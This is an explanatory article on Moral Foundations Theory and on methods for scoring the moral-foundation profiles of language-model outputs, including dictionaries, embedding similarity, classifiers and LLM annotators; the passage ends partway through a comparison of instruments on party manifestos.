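# Moral-foundation profiles of language model outputs, and what a single partisanship score leaves out

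## What are the five moral foundations, and how do they relate to left and right?

Moral Foundations Theory is a theory in social psychology that sorts people's moral concerns into five kinds, called foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Psychologists developed it to describe moral differences between cultures, and later used it to describe differences between the political left and right. Computer scientists have since applied its questionnaires and word lists to language models, the systems behind chatbots. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) reviews that work. These methods produce a moral-foundation profile, which is a set of five scores, one per foundation, for a text, a model or a group of people.

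Suppose someone asks two language models whether the government should cap the interest on payday loans, and both outputs support the cap. One answer is that the loans push struggling families into debts that make them lose their homes and damage their health. The other is that lenders unfairly charge their poorest customers the most for the same money. Both answers would get the same score on a scale that only runs from left to right. A moral-foundation profile would separate them, because the appeal to harm raises the care score and the appeal to unfairness raises the fairness score. An answer could also support the cap on the grounds that usury is a sin, which would count toward sanctity.

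### Where the theory came from

Psychologists long treated morality as a matter of justice, rights and welfare, all of which concern protecting individuals. The anthropologist Richard Shweder thought this was too narrow. He and his colleagues found that Brahmins in India consider it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death, a rule few Western philosophers would consider a matter of justice. Shweder's group proposed that most cultures use three "ethics": autonomy, which covers harm and rights; community, which covers duty, obedience and group cohesion; and divinity, which covers purity and the control of bodily appetites. On this view, educated Westerners are unusual because they rely only on the ethic of autonomy.

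The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph built on this in a 2004 article in *Daedalus*, which Haidt describes as the first statement of the theory. They searched lists of virtues from many cultures for widespread concerns for which evolutionary theorists had already published a plausible account of the underlying psychology. Fairness, for example, matched work on reciprocal altruism, the trading of favors over time. Purity matched work on disgust, which keeps people away from sources of disease. The list soon settled at five. Haidt and colleagues hold that people are born with a first draft of all five, which upbringing and culture then revise, and that this explains why moralities differ so much between societies.

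### The five foundations

Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*, asked people how much money they would need to perform various unpleasant acts, with "never for any amount of money" as the highest option. The acts illustrate what each foundation covers.

Care, which older papers call harm, is concern about suffering. *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022), a collection of hand-labeled online comments, lists kindness and nurturing among the virtues of care, and violence and abuse among its vices. Sticking a pin into a child's palm violates care. Fairness is concern about justice and honest dealing. Its opposite is cheating, such as throwing out a box of ballots to help a favored candidate.

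Loyalty, called ingroup in older papers, covers patriotism and sacrifice for the group, and its opposite is betrayal. Burning one's country's flag violates it, even in private. Authority is deference to legitimate rank and to tradition, and its opposite is subversion. Cursing one's parents to their face is an example of a violation. Sanctity, which many papers call purity, is concern about contamination of body or spirit. Its virtues include cleanliness and chastity, and its vices include sin and degradation. One test of it was whether people would accept a blood transfusion from a child molester.

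Graham and colleagues call care and fairness the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals. They call loyalty, authority and sanctity the binding foundations, because these tie people into groups, roles and duties. They claim that this distinction captures a good deal of the left-right divide, mostly in the United States, but warn against equating it with left and right. Communist movements have put the group far above the individual, and free-market libertarians on the right prize the individual above almost everything.

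### How a person gets a score

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) has two halves. In the first, people rate how relevant considerations such as "Whether or not someone acted unfairly" (fairness) are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the second, they rate how much they agree with statements such as "I am proud of my country's history" (loyalty). Each answer is scored from 0 to 5, and the standard version has six items per foundation, so the total for each foundation runs from 0 to 30. Two more items only check whether people are paying attention.

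*The Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) reports that the average politically moderate American scores 20.2 on care, 20.5 on fairness, 16.0 on loyalty, 16.5 on authority and 12.6 on sanctity. These five scores make up a profile, and dividing each by their sum, 85.8, gives the foundation shares, such as 0.24 for care and 0.15 for sanctity. Shares are useful when one person or model rates everything higher than another does.

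In the Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFV), respondents judge concrete wrongs instead of abstract principles. Each vignette describes, in one sentence, something the respondent is supposed to have seen. In one loyalty vignette, a US ambassador is "joking in Great Britain about the stupidity of Americans." (*Moral foundations of pro-choice and pro-life women* changed the diplomat to a Polish ambassador in Germany.) Respondents rate the act on a five-point scale from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong," and each foundation's score is the average of its ratings. The two instruments can give different results for the same person, who may rate loyalty as highly relevant to morality but see little wrong with the ambassador's joke.

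### What liberals and conservatives scored

Graham and colleagues predicted in 2009 that American liberals would rest their morality mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives would draw on all five foundations about equally. They tested this in four studies. In the first, 1,613 adults from the United States, Britain and elsewhere rated how relevant various considerations were to their moral judgments. In the second, 2,212 Americans also rated their agreement with moral statements. The third asked 8,193 participants how much money they would need to be paid to do things that violated each foundation. In the fourth, the researchers counted moral words in sermons, using a predecessor of the word lists now used to score text automatically.

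Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) later published the group means from the second study in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*. The study included 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives, of whom about two-thirds completed each half of the questionnaire. All scores run from 0 to 5.

| Foundation | Relevance: liberals | Relevance: conservatives | Agreement: liberals | Agreement: conservatives |
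|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 4.00 | 3.43 | 3.53 | 2.98 |
| Fairness | 3.78 | 3.11 | 3.76 | 3.05 |
| Loyalty | 2.60 | 2.72 | 1.85 | 2.32 |
| Authority | 2.44 | 2.88 | 2.39 | 3.58 |
| Sanctity | 2.33 | 3.02 | 1.63 | 3.04 |

The two relevance columns have almost identical totals, 15.15 for liberals and 15.16 for conservatives. On this measure, the two sides care about morality about equally overall, but conservatives spread their concern more evenly across the five foundations. Their relevance means range from 2.72 to 3.43, compared with 2.33 to 4.00 for liberals and 2.14 to 4.11 for the most liberal participants.

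These differences are real but smaller than people often describe. *When morality opposes justice* (Haidt and Graham, 2007) said that justice makes up half of the moral world for liberals and only a fifth for conservatives. In the relevance ratings above, fairness has a share of 0.25 among liberals and 0.21 among conservatives, so the earlier estimate was about right for conservatives but twice the measured share for liberals. Participants also exaggerated the differences. When they filled in the questionnaire as a "typical conservative" would, they rated the relevance of care at 2.46, a full point below conservatives' own rating.

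The pattern survived statistical controls for age, gender, education and income, and later researchers have replicated it several times. The money study only partly fits the pattern. As predicted, conservatives demanded more money than liberals to violate the binding foundations. But once the researchers controlled for religious attendance and demographics, conservatives were also very slightly less willing than liberals to violate care and fairness. Graham and colleagues suggest that conservatives dislike moral trade-offs in general, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

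The same study included 1,034 libertarians, who were the least likely to refuse an act outright on each of the five foundations. Their profile was closer to that of liberals than to that of conservatives, even though libertarians may well support the Republican Party for economic reasons. This is the best evidence in the 2009 paper that a moral-foundation profile can contain information that a left-right position leaves out.

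There are also reasons to be cautious about the group means. The participants were volunteers who had found a research website. Some of the scales were also poor. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a set of items moves together, was 0.24 for the four loyalty statements, and the conventional minimum is 0.70. The political gap also depends on the instrument. In vignette experiments in Britain and the United States, people from opposite ends of the political spectrum ranked concrete wrongs in largely the same order but agreed much less about the MFQ items.

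The difference between left and right also depends on how the items are worded. An item about respecting authority doesn't specify whose authority, so a reader may picture a police chief or a climate scientist. *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values* reworded items to name a liberal or a conservative group, and found that the effect of ideology depends on which group is named. Surveys that followed the same people over time suggest that ideology shapes foundation scores rather than the reverse, since ideology predicted later scores but was not itself predicted by earlier ones.

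### Liberty, and two meanings of fairness

Two revisions of the theory bear directly on politics. One is a proposed sixth foundation, liberty, which covers resentment of domination and coercion. Arguments from freedom don't clearly fit any of the original five. A model that produced arguments against drug laws, gun laws and high taxes, always on the ground that people should run their own lives, might score low on all five, much as the libertarians did. A reader of the profile could then mistake a strong moral position for the lack of one.

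Adding liberty helps, but the score then depends on whose liberty the items describe. *Political orientation, moral foundations, and COVID-19 social distancing* added nine liberty items to the MFQ. Six concern economic liberty, such as the right of successful business people to enjoy their wealth as they choose, and three concern the freedom to live as one likes so long as others can do the same. Economic liberty is a core value of the free-market right. The liberty vignettes in the MFV, however, are mostly about people in positions of power over others, such as a man who forbids his wife to wear clothes he has not approved. Liberals judged these violations slightly more harshly than conservatives did (the correlation between liberty scores and conservatism was −0.14).

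*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) introduced the more important revision, a new questionnaire called the MFQ-2, developed with data from 25 populations. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) It replaces the fairness score with separate scores for equality, the concern that people get equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, the concern that people get what their effort and merit deserve. Discrimination violates equality, for example, and nepotism violates proportionality. Atari and colleagues stress that these are not two ends of one scale. Many people want hard work to be rewarded and also want less inequality.

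The older instrument does not separate two ideas of fairness, equality and proportionality. Suppose one answer to a question about income tax supports a steeply progressive tax because it is unfair that some have so much and others so little, while another supports a flat tax because it is unfair to take more from people who earned more. Both answers appeal to fairness, so a five-part profile would score them the same, although even a crude left-right score would tell them apart. Similarly, if one respondent scores 4.5 on equality and 2.0 on proportionality and another scores the reverse, a single fairness score that averages the two gives each of them 3.25.

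Part of the well-known liberal lead on fairness seems to come from which kind of fairness the questions sample. The MFQ's fairness items include people being treated differently from others and people being denied their rights, and liberals score higher on them. The MFV's fairness vignettes are about cheating and free riding, such as jumping a queue or lying about hours worked, and scores on these have no clear relation to ideology. Graham and colleagues had acknowledged in 2009 that there may be "kinds of fairness that conservatives care more about than do liberals."

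*Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (Howard, Su and Fraser, 2026) notes that findings from the MFQ-2 challenge the division between individualizing and binding foundations when researchers compare cultures. Researchers are still studying the questionnaire's links with politics in some countries. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) sets out a plan to examine them in about 1,200 people.

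### Does it all come down to harm?

The main objection to the theory is that morality has one foundation, harm, rather than five. The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray argue that people judge an act immoral when they perceive someone deliberately damaging a vulnerable victim. To a patriot, burning the flag hurts the nation. To a devout believer, sexual license hurts the soul, and a son who eats meat in mourning may injure his dead father. An outside researcher who calls such acts harmless is reporting only their own perception. On this account, liberals and conservatives share a single moral sense and disagree about who is getting hurt.

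Defenders of several foundations reply mostly with data on how people's ratings cluster. If perceived harm alone drove every moral judgment, people who condemned one kind of wrong harshly should tend to condemn all kinds harshly, and one underlying factor should account for the ratings. In their first three studies, Graham and colleagues found that a model with five correlated factors fit better than models with one factor, two (individualizing and binding) or three (Shweder's ethics). Ratings of the vignettes by 416 people gave a similar result. Cheating, disloyalty, disrespect, degradation and coercion formed largely separate clusters, and harm itself split into emotional and physical harm. People can also identify what kind of wrong an act is. For every vignette kept in the set, at least 60% of raters picked the intended foundation as the main reason the act was wrong.

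This evidence proves less than its defenders would like. Raters who must choose one main reason may still see harm in the background. Outperforming a one-factor model is also a weak test, and the five-factor model still fits poorly. Atari and colleagues report that its fit falls substantially below conventional thresholds, and *Remapping the foundations of morality* found that no existing model of the MFQ fitted well. The clusters are also consistent with Schein and Gray's account. If some people see victims in flag burning and others see them in queue jumping, ratings will cluster by topic even when harm drives every one of them.

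So the human data support using five scores as a description, because one overall score would lose information about which wrongs a person condemns. They leave open whether five separate psychological systems produce the pattern. Only the description matters for profiles of language models, since the evolutionary explanation, such as disgust evolving to avoid disease, is not thought to apply to them. Whether models represent the foundations separately inside their networks is a different question, with its own evidence. A profile describes what a model's outputs express, for example that its answers invoke suffering far more often than purity. It does not by itself show that the model values care in a way that would guide its behavior in other settings. Graham and colleagues were careful about this distinction even with people, describing their relevance ratings as "self-theories about moral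 judgment."

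## How does a dictionary turn a text into five moral scores?

A moral foundations dictionary lists words by foundation, and a program counts how often those words appear in a text, such as a chatbot's answer about payday loans. This can produce a profile from any text, whereas a questionnaire needs a person or model to answer its items. The method takes little computation, and anyone can see which words produced a score. But it is crude, and the result depends a good deal on which list the program uses and what it divides the counts by.

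### Counting the words

The program splits the text into words, removes the punctuation and puts everything in lower case. Some programs also drop stop words, such as "the" and "of", which carry little meaning. The program then looks up each remaining word in the dictionary.

An entry in the oldest dictionary can be a stem, which stands for every word that begins with it. With the stem "venerat", for example, "venerated" and "veneration" both count as hits for authority. A stem that is too short catches unrelated words. *Moral Foundations Analysis* (Takimoto, Son and Dalieh), a teaching exercise on campaign speeches, uses a word list drawn from a database of synonyms rather than one of the standard dictionaries. One of its stems is "adult", apparently cut down from a word like "adulterate", so a candidate who mentions adult education scores a hit for both fairness and sanctity.

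Newer dictionaries list whole words instead, which avoids the "adult" problem but misses some forms. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* that one list contains "deify" but not "deified", so their program also looks up each word's base form.

Every match adds one to the count for its foundation. A word that belongs to two foundations adds one to both counts. For example, the original dictionary lists "exploit" under care and sanctity.

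The older dictionaries also split each foundation into virtue words and vice words. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) gives "compassion" as an example of a care virtue and "harm" as a care vice. Researchers can keep the ten categories separate or merge them into five. Merging makes sense for a profile, since praising kindness and condemning cruelty both express concern about suffering. Nguyen and colleagues merge them, partly because cultures disagree about what counts as a virtue. But merging can hide a political difference. They cite a study of news outlets by Mokhberian and colleagues, in which conservative outlets tended to stress the virtues of sanctity, such as austerity, and liberal ones tended to condemn its vices, such as dirtiness. A merged count would record both simply as sanctity.

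Simple counting also ignores context. "This is not unjust" scores the same single hit for fairness as "this is unjust".

### Three dictionaries

Jesse Graham and Jonathan Haidt compiled the original Moral Foundations Dictionary, now often called MFD 1.0, from thesauruses and conversations with colleagues. It has 324 entries, which *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media* breaks down into 156 whole words and 168 stems. A few entries are general moral terms that belong to no foundation.

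To build a longer list, MFD 2.0, the psychologist Jeremy Frimer and colleagues started with a few typical words for each category and used word embeddings to find similar ones. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. The team then checked the suggestions by hand and kept the ones that fit. The result has 2,014 words according to Zangari and colleagues, or 2,104 according to Nguyen and colleagues. To test it, the team had more than 1,000 people from 58 countries write short essays, each about one of the ten virtue and vice categories. Provalis Research (2025), a company that distributes the dictionary with its software, reports that the new lists matched the topics of the essays better on average than the old ones.

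Nearly every word in MFD 2.0 has a single category, but there are exceptions, such as "allegiance", which appears under both loyalty and authority. Zangari and colleagues leave out these exceptions when they describe each word as having a single category.

Hopp, Fisher and colleagues (2021), in *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD)*, objected to both lists. They doubted that a few experts could tell which words strike ordinary people as moral, or that a word belongs to one foundation whatever the context. So they recruited 854 Americans online, roughly matched to the population by gender and party, and asked each of them to read at least 15 news articles. For each article, an annotator received one foundation at random and highlighted the passages that seemed to reflect it. The team then gave each word a score for each foundation:

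score of a word for a foundation = times annotators highlighted the word for that foundation ÷ times annotators assigned that foundation saw the word

In a hypothetical example from Hopp and colleagues, annotators looking for care see "kill" 500 times and highlight it 400 times, which gives it a care score of 0.8. The published score is 0.4, according to *A Moral- and Event- Centric Inspection of Gender Bias in Fairy Tales* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2022). Hopp's team dropped words that annotators had rarely seen or highlighted, which left 3,270. Each word has five scores from 0 to 1, one per foundation, and five sentiment values from −1 to 1, which describe how negative or positive the highlighted passages were. For "kill" in care passages, the sentiment value is −0.69.

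| | MFD 1.0 | MFD 2.0 | eMFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 324 words and stems | 2,014 words | 3,270 words |
| Origin of the words | Experts | Experts, with suggestions from word embeddings | News passages highlighted by a crowd |
| What each word has | One or more categories | Usually one category | Five scores from 0 to 1 |
| Some care words | abuse, benefit, fight | discomfort, mother, nurse | cruel, income, drivers |
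| Some fairness words | balance, constant, honesty | liar, mislead, trust | rigged, excessive, tariffs |

The odd eMFD words result from the method. People highlighted whole passages, so a word's score depends on the words that appeared around it. "Income" and "drivers" have higher care scores than "killed". The articles also date from November 2016 to January 2017, just after Donald Trump's election. "Swamp" and "rigged" are among the highest-scoring words for sanctity, probably because Trump had promised to "drain the swamp" and had called the election rigged. I expect scores like these to mean little for a chatbot's answer about wetlands.

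The lists also have little in common. Nguyen and colleagues expanded the stems of MFD 1.0 into full words and found that fewer than half of those words appear in MFD 2.0. Of the eMFD's words, 89.5% appear in neither older list. When Hopp and colleagues scored 1,985 news articles with both the eMFD and MFD 2.0, the correlation between the two dictionaries' scores was 0.62 for care vice words but only 0.16 for loyalty vice words. A claim that one model's outputs use more loyalty language than another's may therefore depend on which dictionary is used.

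Zangari and colleagues describe another list, LibertyMFD, which covers the proposed sixth foundation. To work in several languages, *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) translated the eMFD by machine, translated the results back into English as a check, and asked native speakers about doubtful words.

### What to divide by

Longer texts contain more moral words, so raw counts are hard to compare. In 6,800 Reddit posts about family conflicts, Nguyen and colleagues found that the number of matches rose with the length of the post. The correlation was 0.59 for MFD 1.0, 0.72 for MFD 2.0 and 0.98 for the eMFD. There are two common ways to correct for length. One is to compute the density:

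density = hits for a foundation ÷ all words in the text

The other is to compute foundation shares, as for the questionnaire, but with hits in place of ratings.

Suppose a 200-word answer has six hits for care, two for fairness and two for authority. The densities are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, and the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the model adds 200 words about how to fill in a loan application, with no moral words, each density falls by half and the shares stay the same. If it instead writes a 200-word sermon with 30, 10 and 10 hits, each density is five times as high and the shares are still the same.

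Density therefore measures how moralized a text is, while shares measure only the mix of foundations. Two models can have identical shares even if one uses moral words far more often than the other. Shares are also unstable when there are few hits. An answer with a single moral word gets a share of 1.0 for that word's foundation, and an answer with none has no shares. It's a good idea to report both measures, along with the number of hits.

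The usual eMFD procedure instead averages each of the five scores across the matching words, so padding an answer with words outside the dictionary does not change the result. The GDELT Project's *Extended Moral Foundation Dictionary (eMFD) Added to GCAM*, a notice from a group that monitors world news, suggests dividing the number of matches by the length of the article to get the density of moral words.

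That density is hard to interpret because the eMFD contains so many everyday words. In the fairy tales that Zhou and colleagues scored, roughly 60% of the words counted as moral (about 1.5 matches for every non-match). The number of matches had a 0.98 correlation with text length, so counting eMFD matches is close to counting words.

### A worked example

Here are two invented answers to the question of whether to cap the interest on payday loans. Each has 60 words. Answer A argues from care:

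> Payday loans should have an interest cap. People on a low income often suffer for years after one small loan. They skip meals, miss rent and lose their cars, and the harm spreads to everyone around them. A mother who borrows for a fridge can end up the victim of fees that double every month. A cap would stop that.

Answer B argues from fairness:

> Payday loans should have an interest cap. Lenders charge one group of borrowers far more than banks charge everyone else to borrow the same amount. That is unjust, and many adverts mislead people about the price. It is discrimination when a lender picks out poor streets for its worst offers. A cap would bring some equity to this market.

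Under MFD 2.0, Answer A has four hits, all for care: "suffer", "harm", "mother" and "victim". Its care density is therefore 4 ÷ 60, or 0.067, and its care share is 1.0. Answer B has four hits for fairness: "unjust", "mislead", "discrimination" and "equity". It also has one for loyalty, because MFD 2.0 lists "group" as a loyalty word. Its fairness share is 0.8 and its loyalty share is 0.2, although nothing in the answer is about loyalty.

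The eMFD calculation below uses the published care score for "suffer", 0.32, and assumed scores for everything else. Suppose that 17 words in each answer match the dictionary, about 60% of the words left after dropping stop words. Suppose also that each matching word scores 0.10 on every foundation unless stated otherwise, which is close to the averages in the fairy tales.

In Answer A, suppose the care scores are 0.35 for "harm", 0.33 for "victim", 0.20 for "mother" and 0.40 for "income". These four words and "suffer" add up to 1.60. The other 12 words add 1.20, so the care score is 2.80 ÷ 17, or 0.165. In Answer B, suppose "discrimination" scores 0.40 on fairness and the other three fairness words score 0.30 each. These four words add up to 1.30 and the other 13 words add another 1.30, so the fairness score is 2.60 ÷ 17, or 0.153. "Pocket" is among the eMFD's highest-scoring words for both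 care and loyalty, so suppose it scores 0.40 on each. That raises both scores to 2.00 ÷ 17, or 0.118.

The table gives each score, followed by the foundation share in brackets.

| Foundation | A, MFD 2.0 | A, eMFD | B, MFD 2.0 | B, eMFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.067 (1.00) | 0.165 (0.29) | 0 (0) | 0.118 (0.20) |
| Fairness | 0 (0) | 0.100 (0.18) | 0.067 (0.80) | 0.153 (0.26) |
| Loyalty | 0 (0) | 0.100 (0.18) | 0.017 (0.20) | 0.118 (0.20) |
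| Authority | 0 (0) | 0.100 (0.18) | 0 (0) | 0.100 (0.17) |
| Sanctity | 0 (0) | 0.100 (0.18) | 0 (0) | 0.100 (0.17) |

Both dictionaries rank the right foundation highest. MFD 2.0 makes Answer A look concerned only with suffering, based on four words. Under the eMFD, the same answer looks almost evenly balanced because a dozen everyday words dilute the five strong ones. The numbers in this example are assumed, but real scores can be similarly flat. For the 4,405 male characters in the fairy tales, the average scores on the five foundations all fell between 0.086 and 0.109. An eMFD score means little by itself and is more useful for comparing texts on the same topic.

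In an answer this short, one word can change the scores a lot. If Answer A mentioned a father instead of a mother, MFD 2.0 would count the word toward authority, and the care share would fall from 1.0 to 0.75 even though the argument was the same. Nguyen and colleagues found this effect in real posts. Posts that mentioned mothers scored higher on care, and posts that mentioned fathers scored higher on authority. Averaging over hundreds of answers reduces the noise from stray words like "group" but does not remove a bias built into the word list.

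### Measuring similarity instead of counting

A dictionary ignores every word it doesn't contain. Embedding similarity avoids this by using the vectors of all the words in a text. The researcher picks a few seed words for a foundation. For care, Nguyen and colleagues used "kindness", "compassion", "nurture", "empathy", "suffer", "cruel", "hurt" and "harm". The program averages the vectors of these words to get one vector for the foundation, and averages the vectors of all the words in the text to get one for the text. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

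score = (text vector · foundation vector) ÷ (length of text vector × length of foundation vector)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the two vectors point in a similar direction. An answer about hunger could score high on care without containing any of the seed words. But averaging a few morally loaded words with dozens of neutral ones reduces their effect on the score.

FrameAxis, a related method, keeps virtue and vice apart. For each foundation, it subtracts the average vector of the vice words from the average vector of the virtue words. The result is an axis that runs from vice to virtue, for example from harm to care. Each word in the text gets a cosine with this axis, which is positive if the word lies toward the virtue end and negative if it lies toward the vice end. The method then computes two numbers:

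bias = Σ n(w) × cos(w, axis) ÷ Σ n(w)

intensity = Σ n(w) × (cos(w, axis) − b)² ÷ Σ n(w)

Here n(w) is the number of times word w occurs in the text, the sums run over the distinct words in the text, and b is the baseline, which is the bias of the whole collection of texts. Bias measures which end of the axis the text leans toward, and intensity measures how strongly its words relate to the axis in either direction.

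If a text has only two words, "protect" with a cosine of 0.4 and "injure" with a cosine of −0.4, and the baseline is zero, the bias is zero because the two words cancel out. The intensity is (0.16 + 0.16) ÷ 2 = 0.16, which still reflects that the text is about harm and protection. For a moral-foundation profile, intensity is therefore closer than bias to a merged count. FrameAxis still depends on someone's choice of virtue and vice words, and much like a word count, it doesn't account for the negation in "not cruel".

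### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from examples that people have labeled. Nguyen and colleagues built one called Mformer by training RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on 87,135 tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments. It consists of five separate classifiers, one per foundation, and each scores a text between 0 and 1. Because Mformer processes words in context, it can in principle distinguish "not unjust" from "unjust".

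The team held back a tenth of the examples for testing and measured accuracy with the AUC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen text that has the foundation higher than one that lacks it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. Mformer scored between 0.83 and 0.85, depending on the foundation, and a simpler classifier scored between 0.76 and 0.81. Embedding similarity scored between 0.51 and 0.59, hardly better than guessing. Word counts fell in between, and newer dictionaries tended to score higher than older ones.

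Mformer's accuracy varies with the kind of text. On tweets it reached 0.91 for authority, while on news sentences it stayed between 0.71 and 0.75. The most relevant test for language models is probably the Moral Integrity Corpus, a set of moral rules of thumb that people wrote in response to chatbot replies. Mformer had not been trained on this corpus and scored between 0.65 and 0.75. Some of its apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. For example, Mformer gave a high fairness score to a rule that it is wrong to fight in an unjust war, but the human label did not include fairness.

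Mformer's scores may also be less reliable for chatbot answers because its training texts averaged only 27 words or word pieces, and chatbot answers are often much longer. Scoring an answer sentence by sentence would keep the inputs closer to that length.

The choice of method can change a study's conclusions. An earlier study used MFD 2.0 on Reddit posts about family and marriage and found that every foundation except fairness was prominent. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with Mformer, only loyalty stood out.

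### Language models as annotators

A researcher can also describe the five foundations to a general-purpose language model and ask which ones a text expresses. This needs no training examples, and the model can handle a long answer as a whole. It can quote the passage that supports each label, which makes the label easier to check.

Early results with single words were poor. *Moral Association Graph* compared foundation scores from GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, with the scores in the eMFD. The correlations were 0.28 for care, 0.20 for fairness, 0.12 for authority and 0.11 for loyalty. The test was partly unfair, since a low care score for "income" would be more accurate than the eMFD's score but would count against the model.

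Newer models do much better on whole texts. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, all leading models in mid-2025, typically ranked among the top quarter of human annotators when labeling social media posts and news for moral foundations. They also missed far fewer moral passages than people did. People often disagree about which foundation a text expresses, so a ranking like this depends on how researchers settle those disagreements.

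If a language model scores the answers of another model trained on similar text, the two may share blind spots, and the scoring model may recognize moral reasoning more easily when it resembles its own. Comparing its scores with human labels for a sample of the same answers would reveal these problems. It would also show whether the model works any better than a word count for the question being studied.

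## Do moral word counts measure moral values?

Comparing a method's scores with human labels tests whether it can find moral language in a text, but not whether that language reflects the values of whoever produced it. For people, researchers can test this second link by comparing what someone writes with the same person's questionnaire answers, and it is weak for most foundations. A count still describes vocabulary, which may be worth knowing about a chatbot, but many things other than values can change it.

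### Facebook posts and questionnaire answers

Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language*, collected 107,798 Facebook posts by 2,691 people who had also filled in the MFQ. They tried to predict each person's five scores from the posts, and tested the predictions on people whose data they had held back. The first three columns of the table show how much of the variation in scores the predictions explained. The table includes BERT, a 2018 language model, for comparison because it uses all of a person's words, not only the moral ones.

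The last column comes from a second analysis, in which they checked whether people who care more about a foundation use more of its words. It gives the change in the rate of MFD 2.0 virtue words when a person's score on that foundation is one standard deviation higher and the other four scores are the same. (The percentages are converted from the published coefficients.)

| Foundation | MFD 1.0 | MFD 2.0 | BERT | Change in the foundation's own virtue words |
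|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 1.0% | 2.7% | 8.8% | +18% |
| Fairness | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3.2% | +11% |
| Loyalty | 1.3% | 2.8% | 11.7% | no clear change |
| Authority | 1.6% | 4.8% | 18.8% | no clear change |
| Sanctity | 2.2% | 10.0% | 20.9% | +42% |

Moral word counts predict sanctity scores best, explaining 10% of the variation. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32 between predicted and actual scores, which is useful for comparing large groups but not for judging one person. For fairness, the same dictionary gives a correlation of about 0.08.

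MFD 2.0 explained 4.8% of the variation in authority scores, yet people who valued authority more did not use more authority words. This is probably because each prediction could use all ten word categories, so words for other foundations accounted for the 4.8%. People with high authority scores tended to write about family and socializing, and people with high loyalty scores wrote about team sports and military service. A dictionary of words like "obey" and "betray" would miss most of these topics.

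Virtue and vice words also showed different patterns. People with stronger sanctity concerns used more words for purity but about 12% fewer words for degradation, so a combined count mixes two opposite trends. Some differences in word use had little to do with moral concern. Women used care words about 46% more often than men of the same age with the same questionnaire scores. This gap was larger than the gap between people whose care scores differed by one standard deviation.

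These figures probably understate how well counting could work. The average participant had written only 1,158 words, which leaves few moral words to count. The questionnaire is also noisy, and the foundations it measures least consistently are the ones predicted worst from the posts. But its consistency (Cronbach's alpha) ranged only from 0.64 for fairness to 0.87 for sanctity, far too narrow a range to explain why BERT did more than six times as well on sanctity as on fairness. More text and a better questionnaire would help, but I doubt they would make fairness words a good guide to how much a person cares about fairness.

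The nearest equivalent of this test for a language model would compare its word counts with its questionnaire answers, but it isn't clear that those answers predict its behavior either.

### Politicians' speeches and tweets

If word counts reflected values, conservative politicians should use more loyalty, authority and sanctity words than liberal ones, since conservatives in surveys care more about those foundations. The evidence is mixed. In 2020 Jeremy Frimer, who had led the work on MFD 2.0, published two replications and six extensions of the original study of sermons. Kennedy and colleagues say this work only partly supported the sermon finding. Frimer found that the links between ideology and moral language in State of the Union addresses, congressional speeches and party platforms were inconsistent and depended on which dictionary he used.

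Wang and Inbar (2020), in *Moral-Language Use by U.S. Political Elites*, used embedding similarity instead of dictionaries of this kind, with four seed words each for the virtue and the vice of every foundation. They scored 687,360 tweets that members of Congress posted between January 2016 and January 2018. Democrats scored 0.19 to 0.39 standard deviations higher than Republicans in all ten categories, including those for loyalty, authority and sanctity, where surveys of the public would suggest the opposite. If these scores directly measured values, they would mean that Democratic politicians care more about authority and sanctity than Republican ones do.

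The timing suggests another explanation, that a party may use more moral language when it loses power. After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, moral language increased among members of both parties, but it increased more among Democrats in nine of the ten categories. Wang and Inbar then scored 2,630,688 House and Senate speeches from 1981 to 2017, a period in which control of each chamber changed several times. Democrats scored higher in only two categories, the virtues of care and fairness. Minority status mattered more consistently than party, as whichever party was in the minority in a chamber used more of most kinds of moral language. An exception was language about the virtues of authority, such as respect and obedience, which the majority used more.

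A party's values probably don't change each time it loses the Senate, but its situation does. Members out of power have more reason to condemn what the government does and to rally supporters. A language model's situation also changes, with every prompt. The same model may well use more moral language when asked about a scandal than when asked how a law works.

### Six instruments and 810 manifestos

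Frimer's results raise the possibility that researchers disagree about politicians partly because they use different instruments. Stecker and Hopp (2025) tested this in *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos* by scoring the same texts with six instruments. (Hopp had earlier led the team that built one of the six, the eMFD.) The texts were 810 manifestos by 324 parties in 29 countries, in English, Spanish, German and Dutch, totaling 961,455 sentences. For the main comparison, they used English translations of the manifestos in other languages.

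Besides the three dictionaries and embedding similarity, they used two newer instruments. Contextualized construct representation (CCR) compares each sentence's vector with the vectors of questionnaire statements for the virtues and of vignettes for the vices. MoralBERT is a set of ten classifiers trained on social media posts that people had labeled.

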